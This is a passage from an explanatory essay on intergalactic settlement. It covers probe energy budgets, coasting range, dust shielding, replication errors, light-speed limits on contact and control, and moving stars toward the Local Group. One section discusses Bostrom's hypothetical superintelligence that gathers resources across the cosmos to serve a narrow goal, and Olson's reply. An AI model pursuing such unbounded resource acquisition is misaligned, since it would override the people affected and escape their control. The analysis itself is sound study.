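| Launch speed | 50% of c | 80% of c | 99% of c | 99% of c |
| Probe mass | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Probes launched | 231 million | 1.52 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
| Total energy, joules | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 5.3 × 10^29 | 9.1 × 10^28 |
| Time with 30 g replicators | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
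| Time with 500-ton replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The six hours in the title are how long the Sun's total output would have to be collected in the fusion case, which needs the most energy. Only about one hour's worth of that output reaches the probes, and the rest is lost in the collectors and launchers. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could reduce the energy needed a hundredfold or more.

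These times account only for energy. With 500-ton replicators, the fission plan would consume about 10^20 kilograms of uranium, but Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains 3 × 10^15 kilograms, so the heavy payload would need a different engine. Mercury does have enough uranium to launch 30-gram replicators.

### Why a coasting probe slows down

A probe coasting between galaxies slows down relative to the galaxies around it, even if it hits nothing. Suppose it passes one galaxy at speed v. After a short time dt it has travelled v dt, and by Hubble's law the galaxies now around it are receding from the first one at Hv dt. The probe is moving in the same direction as they are, so it passes them more slowly than it passed the first. Repeating this step shows that a slow probe's speed relative to its surroundings falls as 1/a, where a is the scale factor. Near the speed of light,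 velocities combine relativistically, so the speed drops less, and the probe's momentum, rather than its speed, falls as 1/a.

For a probe launched at half the speed of light, momentum divided by mc starts at 0.577. With x = 1/a, its later speed as a fraction of c is 0.577x/√(1 + 0.333x²). Its comoving range is given by the integral used for the radius of the affectable universe, with the integrand multiplied by this fraction. The second factor in the table comes from that earlier calculation with Ord's cosmological values.

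| x | Probe's speed, fraction of c | 1/√(0.692 + 0.308x³) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.397 | 1.103 | 0.438 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 1.170 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 1.198 | 0.171 |
| 0 (infinite future) | 0 | 1.202 | 0 |

Simpson's rule gives 0.299, and multiplying by 14.4 billion light years gives a range of 4.3 billion light years. A probe that maintained its speed would travel half as far as light, so its range would be 8.25 billion light years.

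A probe could travel farther by stopping at galaxies on the way to refuel and launch again. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong, based on older cosmological values, in which a probe launched once at half the speed of light reaches 4.0 billion light years. Stopping every billion years extends this to 7.5 billion, close to the 7.7 billion it would reach if it kept a constant speed. Few stops are needed because the expansion of the universe takes billions of years to slow a probe appreciably.

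The slowing also reduces the rocket mass needed for braking, which the rocket table doesn't account for. By the time the scale factor has doubled, a probe launched at 50% of light speed is moving at 28% of it, and a fission rocket of about 40 kilograms could stop the payload, compared with the 31 tons needed at the original speed. In the fourth column of the launch table, expansion does nearly all the braking, but a probe launched at 99% of light speed would need some 110 billion years to slow to 1%. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest the method only for the most distant galaxies.

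### How many galaxies are within reach

The "settleable universe" is Ord's term for the region that spacecraft can reach. If the spacecraft maintain a fraction f of the speed of light, its radius is f times that of the affectable universe, and its volume is f³ times as large. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach one thousandth of the matter that light can reach.

*Eternity in six hours* assumes a single launch and gives smaller volumes:

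| Launch speed | Coasting range, billion light years | Galaxies reached | Share of affectable volume, coasting | Share if speed is kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | 4.0 | 116 million | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| 80% of c | 7.6 | 762 million | 12% | 51% |
| 99% of c | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 65% | 97% |

The first row appears to conflict with Ord's numbers. One eighth of his 17.5 billion galaxies, before rounding, is 2.2 billion, about 19 times Armstrong and Sandberg's 116 million. Most of the gap comes from coasting, which roughly halves the range and so divides the volume by seven, leaving about 310 million galaxies. Ord also assumes 0.0009 galaxies per cubic mega-light-year, while the counts in *Eternity in six hours* imply about 0.0004 because they include only bright galaxies. Correcting for this leaves around 145 million. The older cosmological values shorten the range slightly and account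 for nearly all of the remaining difference.

The cube rule thus describes a civilisation that refuels on the way. A probe launched at 10% of light speed that then coasts reaches about 0.8 billion light years, and a sphere of that radius contains about one nine-thousandth of the affectable volume. Ord adds that below about 2% of light speed, the reachable volume depends on how galaxies are distributed around the starting point, and a craft slower than about 0.2% of light speed may be unable to escape the Milky Way.

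### Could a replicator work?

The plan depends on self-replicating probes, which no one has built. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) notes that they have remained hypothetical through decades of proposals, and that the only self-replicating hardware at the time consisted of self-assembling systems. Ellery is far more confident in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025). He considers self-replication a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar propulsion, and suggests that a replicator could build nuclear reactors from materials on the Moon.

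An engineer with a career in metallurgy disagrees in Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). He argues that asteroid material would be easy to dig up but hard to separate into useful elements. On Earth, separation relies on gravity, water and air. Electrostatic and magnetic methods might work without them, but nobody has demonstrated either on an industrial scale in microgravity, and both perform poorly with fine, clinging dust.

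Armstrong and Sandberg reply to this kind of worry by noting that roots already extract minerals from many kinds of ground, and that a replicator could also use lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. The comparison supports a small payload better than it supports a working refinery, since roots depend on water and acorns grow in soil and air. If refining requires heavy equipment, the 500-ton bound shows that there would still be enough energy. The main doubt is whether a machine of any size can make all its own parts without outside help.

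### Billions of years in transit

A probe launched at half the speed of light takes more than four billion years to travel two billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that intergalactic flight differs from interstellar flight mainly in its length, so a payload that can stay inert on an interstellar flight could probably do so on an intergalactic one. But they also expect the probe to repair itself after small impacts, which it cannot do while everything on board is inert. Ord lists tough construction, self-repair and spare craft as possible answers, and says the engineering would have to be very impressive.

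The plan includes spare probes only to make up for losses to dust. If each probe also had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing for some other reason, about 2% would survive four billion years, and each galaxy would need 55 launches for one expected arrival. At ten times that failure rate, each galaxy would need about 2 × 10^17 launches.

Fuel also decays, which Armstrong and Sandberg do not take into account. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so only about 2% of it would remain after four billion years. The fission rocket as designed would suit trips of a few hundred million light years. A reactor that bred its fuel from thorium, which has a half-life of 14 billion years, might go farther. The tritium in the fusion rocket would decay into helium-3 within decades, but helium-3 also fuses with deuterium and releases about as much energy.

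### Flying through dust and gas

Engineers have studied much shorter flights in more detail, especially those of tiny craft to Proxima Centauri, 4.24 light years away, at 20% of the speed of light. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of material on the journey. Probes flying edge-on would be hit every 3.2 seconds on average. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) says a centimetre of graphite or quartz should stop all but the largest grains, and recommends sending a swarm in case those hit some of the probes. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), which summarises studies at 5% to 50% of light speed, reports that graphite withstands some kinds of bombardment better than quartz.

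*Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) finds that even a craft one centimetre wide, which has about the frontal area that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, needs tens of grams of shielding. That is heavy compared with a 30-gram payload. A 30-gram shield that stayed on until landing would double every mass in the rocket table. Dropping it before braking would avoid the extra fuel but expose the payload to dust in the target galaxy.

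Intergalactic trips are about a billion times longer than the flight to Proxima, but they cross much emptier space. At the dust density in *Eternity in six hours*, a probe coasting four billion light years would sweep up about 4 × 10^-7 kilograms per square metre of frontal area. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* gives 4 × 10^-8 for the trip to Proxima, only ten times less, so the shielding studies are more relevant than one would expect from the distances. Speed is the larger difference, because each grain carries 7.5 times as much energy at 50% of light speed as at 20%, and nearly 300 times as much at 99%.

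Gas is a separate hazard because it hits a fast probe like a particle beam. Sandberg calculates that ordinary interstellar gas would deliver 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe travelling at 87% of light speed. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) concludes that a large probe could absorb tens of megawatts while losing practically no speed. The gas therefore heats and damages such a probe without helping it to stop. Researchers are still working on shields for slower craft. *Beyond Beryllium* (2026) uses AI to search for materials that could protect a ship at 12% of light speed, where each square centimetre of the shield would be hit by 5.6 × 10^18 particles over 49 years.

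A magnetic sail could slow a probe by using a current in a superconducting loop to deflect charged particles. If it worked, the probe would need much less rocket fuel. But according to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, magnetic sails are usable only on craft that are already massive, such as nuclear rockets. They might help the fission and fusion probes, but would be of little use to the one-kilogram version.

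### Errors in copying

A machine that copies itself imperfectly may pass its defects on. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that quality could decline from one generation to the next until the spread stops, which it calls an error catastrophe. More accurate copying could prevent this in principle, as it does in living cells, but the paper argues that sensible designers would have no reason to make copying that accurate.

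The direct-launch plan is much less exposed to copying errors than a slow advance from star to star, because it needs far fewer generations of probes. If each generation kept 99% of the previous one's quality, 97% would remain after three generations, but only 0.004% after a thousand. Copying within each new swarm still matters, since one replicator has to give rise to billions of machines, but the factories there could check their work against the original blueprint.

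Errors could also produce machines that still copy themselves well but no longer do what they were built to do. *SETI in 2022* (2024) reports the argument that a successful mutant would replace its ancestors and continue the expansion. If so, errors need not stop the spread, but the machines might not do what their sender wanted when they arrive. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes scouts whose programming errors accumulate until some of their descendants destroy planets.

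According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), Carl Sagan and William Newman calculated that self-replicating probes, if left unchecked, could convert the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies of themselves within two million years. They thought this danger so obvious that no intelligent species would build such probes. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to arguments like this that every group able to launch probes would have to hold back, or somebody would have to stop those that did not.

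### When to launch, and how fast

*Eternity in six hours* shows that an expansion would be cheap, without trying to make it fast. In *Space races*, Sandberg asks what a civilisation in a hurry should do, assuming that it can convert matter entirely into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²).

Spending half of the resources on energy gives 87% of the speed of light. Beyond some point, dust and radiation prevent further gains.

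A ship that leaves later can arrive earlier if it is faster. Over a distance L, a delay d leads to an earlier arrival if L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d, where v₁ is the speed available now and v₂ the speed available after the delay. For a trip of a billion light years near the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion justifies waiting up to about a year. Groups whose technology is still improving should therefore often delay launching.

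If two groups compete for the same galaxies, start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a faster probe to every target and arrive first everywhere. Concentrating on a few targets may not help the weaker group, because its rival can do the same. The weaker group's better options are to keep its plans secret, launch early or send risky probes that might arrive first by luck. Once both groups' probes reach the maximum practical speed, extra resources can't make them any faster.

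The weaker group can also gather resources close to home before launching at a distant target. In Sandberg's example, the target is 200 light years away and the stronger group holds 80% of a solar system's resources. The stronger group launches at once at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. If the weaker group also launched at once, it would reach only 55% of light speed and need more than 360 years. If it first occupies nearby systems and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It loses if it gathers resources for less than seven years or more than forty. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby systems itself before launching farther out, and Sandberg recommends the same order even to a civilisation with no rivals.

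## Acting as one agent across billions of light years

Once probes had settled millions of galaxies, the settlements could work together only by sending messages at the speed of light across expanding space. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a settlement could exchange with the civilisation's home galaxy before expansion cut them off, and finds that settlements across most of a fast-growing civilisation's territory could exchange none.

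### A budget for travel and messages

Olson models the civilisation as a sphere that grows from its home galaxy at an average speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. Spacecraft settle each galaxy they reach and launch again from there, which keeps their speed roughly constant on the comoving map. He assumes no other civilisation obstructs the expansion. He takes R_max, the comoving distance that light leaving today can cover, to be 16.6 billion light years, slightly more than Ord's figure.

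He treats R_max as a budget, and charges each stage of a mission for the distance that light could have covered in the same time. A flight to a galaxy at comoving distance R costs R/v, because light would have gone 1/v times as far as the spacecraft. Each signal between the settlement and home then costs R. If there is exactly enough time for n signals in turn, starting with the settlement's first report, then

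R/v + nR = R_max.

Take a galaxy four billion light years away and spacecraft that travel at half the speed of light. The flight uses up eight of the 16.6 billion light years. A report home uses another four and the reply four more, which leaves 0.6 billion, too little for a third signal. Solving the equation for R gives the greatest distance that allows n signals:

R_n = vR_max/(1 + vn).

R₀ is the edge of the territory, where spacecraft arrive but no signal ever gets home. R₁ is the farthest distance from which a report can get home, and R₂ is the farthest at which the sender can also receive a reply. The share of the final territory inside R_n is (R_n/R₀)³, or 1/(1 + vn)³.

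| Expansion speed | R₀, billion light years | R₁ | R₂ | Share of territory that can never signal home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of c | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 26% of c | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 50% of c | 8.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 70% |
| 80% of c | 13.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 83% |
| 99% of c | 16.4 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 87% |

Half of the territory is out of contact when (1 + v)³ = 2, which gives v = 0.26. As v approaches the speed of light, that share approaches seven eighths. Olson compares settling the region beyond R₁, as seen from home, to settling the inside of a black hole. A spacecraft heading there could send reports home on the way, but none sent after it passed R₁ would ever arrive.

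Expanding faster lets a civilisation stay in touch with a larger region, because R₁ grows with speed. At 99% of light speed, the region that can signal home has about 14 times the volume that it has at 26%. Slower expansion raises the proportion of settlements in contact, shown in the last column, only because it never reaches the more distant ones.

### How many messages the neighbours get

The budget equation also gives the number of signals for a known distance: n = R_max/R − 1/v. Olson gets approximately 2,770 for NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy that is not gravitationally bound to the Local Group, about six million light years away. Travel speed barely affects this number, since 1/v is only 2 at half the speed of light and 10 at a tenth of it. The nearest separate group of galaxies, around IC 342, is 11 million light years away and allows about 1,510 signals. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster,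 at 230 million light years, allows around 70. The number of signals within the Local Group is not limited in this way.

These totals count signals in both directions, so NGC 300 and the Milky Way could complete fewer than 1,400 exchanges. Each exchange would take longer than the last. Light sent from here uses up half of its remaining comoving range in about 12 billion years, so roughly half of all the signals would have to travel in the first 12 billion years. When the remaining range has fallen to 12 million light years, twice the distance to NGC 300, a single signal there will take about 12 billion years. The remaining range would then equal the distance back, so the reply would keep getting closer to the Milky Way but never arrive.

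Ord derives nearly the same limit without assuming any particular settlement. In a sphere with a radius of 8.2 billion light years, half that of the affectable universe, any two points are close enough for a signal sent now from one to reach the other. This is the largest region in which every point can affect every other, and it contains around two billion galaxies. It matches Olson's R₁ for expansion at nearly the speed of light, apart from the small difference in R_max.

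Two points on opposite edges of this sphere could barely exchange one signal each way if both sent it today, and neither could answer. Settlements there could not send signals today, because spacecraft would first have to travel out and build them. If spacecraft from the centre set up two settlements at distance R on opposite sides, a signal between them would have to cross 2R, the same distance as a report home and a reply. R₂ is therefore also the limit within which every settlement could hear from every other at least once. For spacecraft travelling near the speed of light, that region is only 1/27 of the final territory, or just under 4%.

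### The eras of connection and isolation

In about 150 billion years, light leaving the Local Group will have a comoving range of only about six million light years, too little to reach the neighbouring groups. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at a similar time, though small groups that are close together but not bound to each other will take longer. Ord divides the history of the universe into an era of connection, in which a typical location has billions of galaxies within reach, and an era of isolation, in which each bound group can no longer reach any other. The date is approximate, and he cites earlier estimates of 100 and 175 billion years.

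Travel between galaxy groups becomes impossible before communication does. After about 80 billion years, a craft limited to 2% of the speed of light could no longer get from the Local Group to another group. For some 70 billion years after that, settlements in neighbouring groups could still talk to each other but could not visit each other, trade goods or send police, unless they had faster ships.

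Ord expects the era of connection to be the harder one to manage. A civilisation would have to reach galaxies before they moved out of range, while keeping its outposts' goals compatible. A war or a destructive ideology could spread from one outpost to others and bring the same disaster to a large region. There would be time for hundreds of round-trip communications between nearby groups. The civilisation would also need to leave each outpost in good condition, socially as well as physically, before contact ended.

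After that, no outpost could harm another. Even vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light, could not cross the gaps between them. Ord suggests this might allow each outpost much more freedom in how it runs itself. Isolation also limits the size of any joint project, because an object that drifts beyond a proper distance of about 17.3 billion light years from its group can never return.

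A civilisation could stop being a single culture long before its parts lost the ability to contact each other. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a single culture depends on collective action, which gets harder as messages take longer to arrive and distance makes coercion impractical. Colonies could not remain one culture if signals between them took a large part of a lifetime, or much longer than their cultures took to change. They would instead form a "supercivilization", the paper's term for many separate civilisations that share some features because of their common origin. According to the paper, these civilisations would be very hard to wipe out because they would develop and diverge faster than news could cross their territory.

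This argument already applies within one galaxy, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the distances between galaxies are typically ten times their size. Olson's figures are therefore upper limits on contact. Each of the 70 messages would take at least 230 million years, so whether settlements could make good use of them depends on how quickly the settlements change between messages.

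### What "control" can mean

A founder can influence a distant settlement by deciding how it starts, by sending it corrections later, or by making decisions jointly with it. These methods require different numbers of signals and allow control at different distances.

An agent can decide how a settlement starts without sending signals after launch, so this kind of influence extends to R₀. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that agreements made before launch could hold after colonies lose contact, especially if the agreements are in some way self-enforcing. For example, every probe could carry the same map of which settlement is entitled to which galaxies, so that neighbours would not have to negotiate. They assume very good, though not perfect, coordination of this sort.

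The founders would have to choose their instructions early and could not renegotiate them later. Sandberg and colleagues think it might be rational for founders who are unsure which values are right to hedge and leave room for alternatives, including those of alien civilisations that the settlers might meet. A rigid plan would be easier to keep uniform, but it would spread any mistake to every galaxy the settlers reached.

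A civilisation can send corrections to settlements too far away to ever report back. If spacecraft travel at 80% of the speed of light to a galaxy 12 billion light years away, home will never hear from the settlement, because the galaxy lies far beyond R₁. But signals from home can still overtake the spacecraft or arrive after they land. Home could keep sending new instructions for about five billion years, until light's remaining range had fallen to 12 billion light years, though it would never learn whether anyone had received them or whether they had helped.

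Home can respond to a problem that has already occurred only after receiving a report of it, and this exchange is possible only within R₂. That region encloses one eighth of the final territory if expansion proceeds at half the speed of light, and about 4% if it proceeds near the speed of light. Even there, the reply addresses a situation that is hundreds of millions or billions of years old. The settlement must also choose to obey, because any force sent to compel it would arrive even later than the reply.

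Joint decisions take more exchanges. If an agreement required ten signals, the limit at half the speed of light would be R₁₀, about 1.4 billion light years, which encloses less than half a per cent of the territory. Two settlements 230 million light years apart would need at least 2.3 billion years to exchange ten signals. They could perhaps agree on plans for the far future, but could not decide together how to respond to a fast-moving threat.

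Settlements with the same goals might coordinate to some extent without messages. If each had an accurate copy of the others' decision procedures, it could work out what they would do with the information available at launch. It could not predict how they would respond to discoveries it had not heard about. Shared goals would remove one cause of conflict, but the settlements could still make incompatible decisions because they knew different things.

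### A superintelligence that cares only about home

Olson applies his result to an argument from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose final goals concern only a small volume of space, such as the place its home planet once occupied. It might still gather resources from the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better ways of arranging that region, or to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might be less useful than the last, but acquiring resources would also take less and less effort, so the expansion could continue indefinitely.

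Olson replies that the benefit falls to exactly zero beyond R₁, because calculations finished there cannot inform decisions at home and material from there cannot strengthen the defences. Up to seven eighths of the territory such an agent could occupy would therefore be worthless to it. Since settling more galaxies would still take resources, the agent would presumably stop at R₁.

The boundary for useful expansion may be even closer than R₁, because a distant computer needs time to work before it sends the answer. Material has to come back by ship, so the round trip takes 2R/v and is possible only within half of R₀. At any constant speed, that is one eighth of the volume the ships could reach on a one-way trip. There is no defensive reason to go farther either, because if a signal from a new settlement could never reach home, neither could an enemy leaving the same place at the same time.

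The conclusion that expansion would stop assumes the agent is certain about cosmology. If it thought dark energy might weaken, resources beyond R₁ would no longer have an expected value of exactly zero, because they might become useful. Bostrom's point about falling costs could then apply again. The agent could wait for more evidence before committing resources to this possibility, but some galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

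Olson's reply also does not refute most of Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom was explaining why an agent with a modest goal might want enormous resources. If the agent expands at close to the speed of light, the region inside R₁ contains around two billion galaxies. For anyone living in those galaxies, an agent that used all of them to protect one planet would have expanded almost as far as its critics feared.

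### Settlements that matter in themselves

An agent may instead value what happens in distant galaxies even if it never learns about it. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish goals that require contact, such as knowledge shared across a whole civilisation, from goals that don't, such as the happiness or beauty of separate places. An agent whose goals require contact has much less reason to expand far beyond its own supercluster, but for other agents each additional galaxy can be worth settling even if it is never heard from again.

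Olson compares settlements beyond the horizon to distant descendants. People may hope that their children will support them in old age, but no one expects practical help from a great-great-grandchild. Many still want to leave their descendants a good world. Similarly, he suggests that the region we could never see might be the most important part of humanity's legacy.

The comparison shows that caring about people one will never meet is quite ordinary. It doesn't show that founders could control what those people would be like, and family history suggests they couldn't. Parents influence their children, who influence theirs, but the first generation's wishes may have little effect on the tenth. Similarly, neighbouring galaxies could stay in touch for a long time while settlements at opposite ends of the chain had nothing in common except their origin.

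Olson argues that expansion would continue despite this drift in goals if each new settlement found its own reason to settle the nearest empty galaxies. One settlement might want knowledge, another more living space and a third religious converts. Settlements that lost interest would stop, but their more ambitious neighbours could go around them. An observer who saw a large, steadily growing sphere therefore could not conclude that a single agent was directing it.

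Ord warns that as a civilisation expanded, its values could drift and be replaced by very different ones, so that we might say the original civilisation had not survived. For its founders, the expansion might then be a failure. Ord does not assume that such drift would be bad, since the later values could be better or worse. But a civilisation would have to allow for this possibility, and might try to prevent it.

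Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly far into the future. They also argue that institutions based on AGI could, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. If they are right, the argument from cultural change in *The Ĝ Infrared Search* would not apply to a civilisation that chose to fix its goals in this way.

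For a settlement to have a 90% chance of keeping its goals for ten billion years, the risk of losing them must average no more than about one in 100 billion per year. Hopping from galaxy to galaxy makes it harder to preserve goals, just as it makes it harder to avoid copying errors. A front that advances four billion light years in hops of ten million makes 400 transfers. For a 90% chance that the goals survive all of them, each transfer must succeed at least 99.97% of the time. Direct launches from home would need far fewer transfers, but the settlements would still have to keep their goals over time.

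### Living in slowed time

A civilisation could also make the delays feel shorter. In relativity, a clock moving at nearly the speed of light, or deep in a gravitational field, records less time than one far away and at rest. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose moving an entire civilisation into such conditions. A lone traveller who crossed the Galaxy and came back would find that tens of thousands of years had passed at home. If everyone's clocks ran slowly, travellers could return to the people they had left.

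One of their options is to live in ships orbiting the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. At a distance r from the centre of a non-rotating black hole, a ship in a circular orbit experiences time more slowly than a distant observer by a factor of

√(r/(r − 3M)),

where M is half the radius of the black hole's event horizon. The factor grows without limit as r approaches 3M, but so does the difference in gravity between one side of a person's body and the other. Reiss and Feng find that people could tolerate a factor of about 100. These orbits are unstable, and a ship would drift out of one in a little over a minute without constant adjustment. They estimate that overcoming the drag of the surrounding gas would take between 4.5 × 10^13 and 4.5 × 10^19 watts for each ship with a frontal area of 1,000 square metres. The lower figure is already several times the 1.2 × 10^13 watts that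 Ord gives for humanity's present power use.

Their more ambitious option is a network of ships that accelerate at about the strength of Earth's gravity, slow down again and meet at fixed points. At top speed, each ship would have a slowing factor of 10,000. Passengers would cover 20,000 light years in 20 years of their own time, and could cross the whole Milky Way in about a century. A civilisation using the Sun's total output could power tens of thousands of ships, each with the mass of a kilometre-wide asteroid. The ships would be easy to destroy, because hitting a stationary 100-kilogram object at top speed would release about as much energy as the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

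Reiss and Feng consider slower clocks only for travel within the Galaxy, but the same arithmetic applies to messages between galaxies. If both ends of a conversation ran 10,000 times slower, the six-million-year wait for a signal from NGC 300 would feel like 600 years, and the 230-million-year wait for one from Perseus–Pisces would feel like 23,000. The total number of signals would still be about 2,770 for NGC 300 and 70 for Perseus–Pisces, because the formula for n contains only the distance, the ship's speed and R_max. Slower clocks would not make light arrive sooner or delay the separation of the galaxies. They would also make the end of contact seem to come sooner, with the 150 billion years before isolation feeling like 15 million.

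If cultures drift according to the time they experience, two slowed settlements would grow apart far less between messages. Digital minds could slow down without fast ships or black holes. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilisation could slow the hardware that runs it or hibernate. All the settlements exchanging messages would have to slow down equally, however, because one that kept its clocks at normal speed would live through 10,000 years for every year the others experienced.

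## Bringing stars home before expansion carries them away

After about 150 billion years, a civilisation in the Local Group will have only the Local Group's matter to use. It could add to this supply by fetching matter from farther away before then. In *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018), Dan Hooper calculates how much starlight a civilisation could save this way. In his scenario, spacecraft fly outwards, surround each star they reach with a Dyson sphere of light collectors, and use the star's light to propel it towards the civilisation. Stars that arrive become gravitationally bound there, so expansion can no longer carry them away.

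Hooper assumes that an advanced civilisation will try to get as much usable energy as it can, and that the present account of dark energy is roughly right. He describes both assumptions as modest.

### Which stars can make the journey

Suppose that the collectors turn a fraction η of a star's light into motion. After a time Δt, the star has received kinetic energy ηLΔt, where L is its luminosity. Setting this equal to ½Mv², for a star of mass M, gives its speed:

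v = √(2ηLΔt/M).

With perfect conversion (η = 1), a star like the Sun reaches 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. Speed grows with the square root of time, so it reaches 3.8% after ten billion.

Heavier stars are far brighter for their mass and accelerate faster, but they burn out sooner. Hooper assumes that luminosity scales with mass as M⁴ for stars of about 0.4 to 2 solar masses and as M^2.3 for lighter ones, and that lifetime scales as M^-2.5. The table applies his formulas to a star 50 megaparsecs (163 million light years) away, assuming that a ship leaves today at 10% of the speed of light and reaches the star when it has just formed.

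| Mass (Sun = 1) | Speed after a billion years | Lifetime, billion years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13% of c | 3,200 | never arrives |
| 0.2 | 0.20% of c | 560 | never arrives |
| 0.5 | 0.42% of c | 57 | arrives after about 32 billion years |
| 1 | 1.2% of c | 10 | burns out at about the time it arrives |
| 2 | 3.4% of c | 1.8 | burns out on the way |

Over their whole lives, the lightest stars release more energy per kilogram than the Sun does, but so slowly that expansion carries them away. Hooper concludes that stars of 0.2 to 1 solar mass are the best targets. A civilisation with a top speed of 10% of light speed could collect them from about 50 megaparsecs away, and one limited to 1% from about 20. These are round figures for the whole range of masses. The calculation behind the table gives a maximum distance of about 35 megaparsecs for a star of 0.2 solar masses and, for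 one of half a solar mass, about 65, which is also Hooper's maximum.

Thirty billion years from now, the faster civilisation would have several thousand times as much starlight bound to the Local Group as it would otherwise. Hooper gets this figure by adding up stars of all masses and ages, but a rough check gives a similar answer. A sphere 50 megaparsecs in radius has 125,000 times the volume of one with a radius of 1 megaparsec, and he assumes that the density of stars in our immediate surroundings is 20 times the cosmic average. Dividing 125,000 by 20 gives about 6,000. The total light then falls substantially over roughly a trillion years, although the smallest stars go on shining.

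The maximum distances assume that every star is new when the ship arrives. This hardly matters for small stars, which change very slowly, but a star like the Sun, with half its life left, would have to start from within about 23 megaparsecs. The journey also uses all the light the star emits along the way, which settlers who stayed beside it could have used for something else.

### Turning starlight into motion

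Hooper leaves it to the advanced civilisation to work out how to convert starlight into motion. The simplest known method is a Shkadov thruster, a set of mirrors that sends a star's light off in one direction so that the recoil pushes the star in the other. Light carries little momentum for its energy, so the speed is only

v = LΔt/(Mc),

or about 0.007% of the speed of light after a billion years for a star like the Sun. That is some 170 times slower than perfect conversion. In ten billion years, and ignoring expansion, the thruster would move the star 3.5 million light years, compared with about 250 million under Hooper's formula. The region that stays bound to the Local Group anyway has a radius of 4.9 million light years, so thrusters alone could rescue only stars already near its edge.

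Hooper suggests throwing out part of the star, or part of another star, as propellant. This gives much more push for the same energy, but some of the energy goes into the propellant. If the star pushes off from an equal mass, each gets half the energy, and the star's speed falls to 71% of Hooper's figure. A real engine could therefore approach perfect conversion only by discarding much more mass than it delivered.

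The formula leaves out two further losses. Expansion slows a moving star as it does a coasting probe, so after ten billion years a Sun-like star would be moving at about 2.9% of light speed instead of 3.8%. The star must also brake, because the Milky Way's escape speed from our position is only 0.2% of light speed and a star arriving at 3% would fly straight through. If braking took as much energy as speeding up, the star would cover about 71% of the distance it would cover in the same time without braking, again ignoring expansion.

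Sandberg and colleagues describe a method that relies less on starlight. Thrusters would nudge stars into close encounters, where they would exchange speed through gravity, as a spacecraft does when it swings past a planet. The stars would eventually pass close to the black hole at the centre of their galaxy and leave at around 1,000 kilometres per second. Sandberg and colleagues propose this as a way to move a galaxy out of the path of a collision, with the ejected stars as exhaust, but a civilisation could also aim the stars towards home. A star that set out today at that speed and then coasted could cover about 27 million light years, roughly half the distance to the Virgo cluster.

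### Moving to a galaxy cluster instead

The astronomer Abraham Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, replies that gravity has already gathered stars into galaxy clusters. Soon after the Big Bang, slightly denser regions began to collapse under their own gravity, and some drew in matter from tens of millions of light years around. Loeb estimates that a cluster contains the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways. An advanced civilisation would only need to travel to one and move from star to star.

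The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested a similar idea to Loeb by e-mail in 2011, before Hooper published his. Dyson proposed that we and any willing neighbours could concentrate matter until its own gravity held it together. Loeb objects that nobody knows how to move a star, that small stars have too little power to travel far, and that Sun-like stars shine for only about ten billion years. The last objection applies mainly to the heaviest stars that Hooper would collect, since a star of half a solar mass would still have about 25 billion years left on arrival.

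Clusters have a clearer advantage as a source of the smallest stars. The most common stars have about a tenth of the Sun's mass and can shine for up to ten trillion years. By Hooper's formulas, a civilisation could not bring them home from beyond about 22 megaparsecs, but if it moved to a cluster, it could use the ones already there.

The centre of the Virgo cluster is about 50 million light years away, and the Coma cluster is six times as far. Loeb calculates that crossing 100 million light years within the present age of the universe requires more than 1% of the speed of light, which is over a hundred times the speed of any chemical rocket so far. A ship that kept moving at 1% of the speed of light could cover at most 165 million light years of comoving distance, however long it travelled. That is enough to reach Virgo, but reaching Coma would require at least 1.8% of the speed of light.

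### What stays together without help

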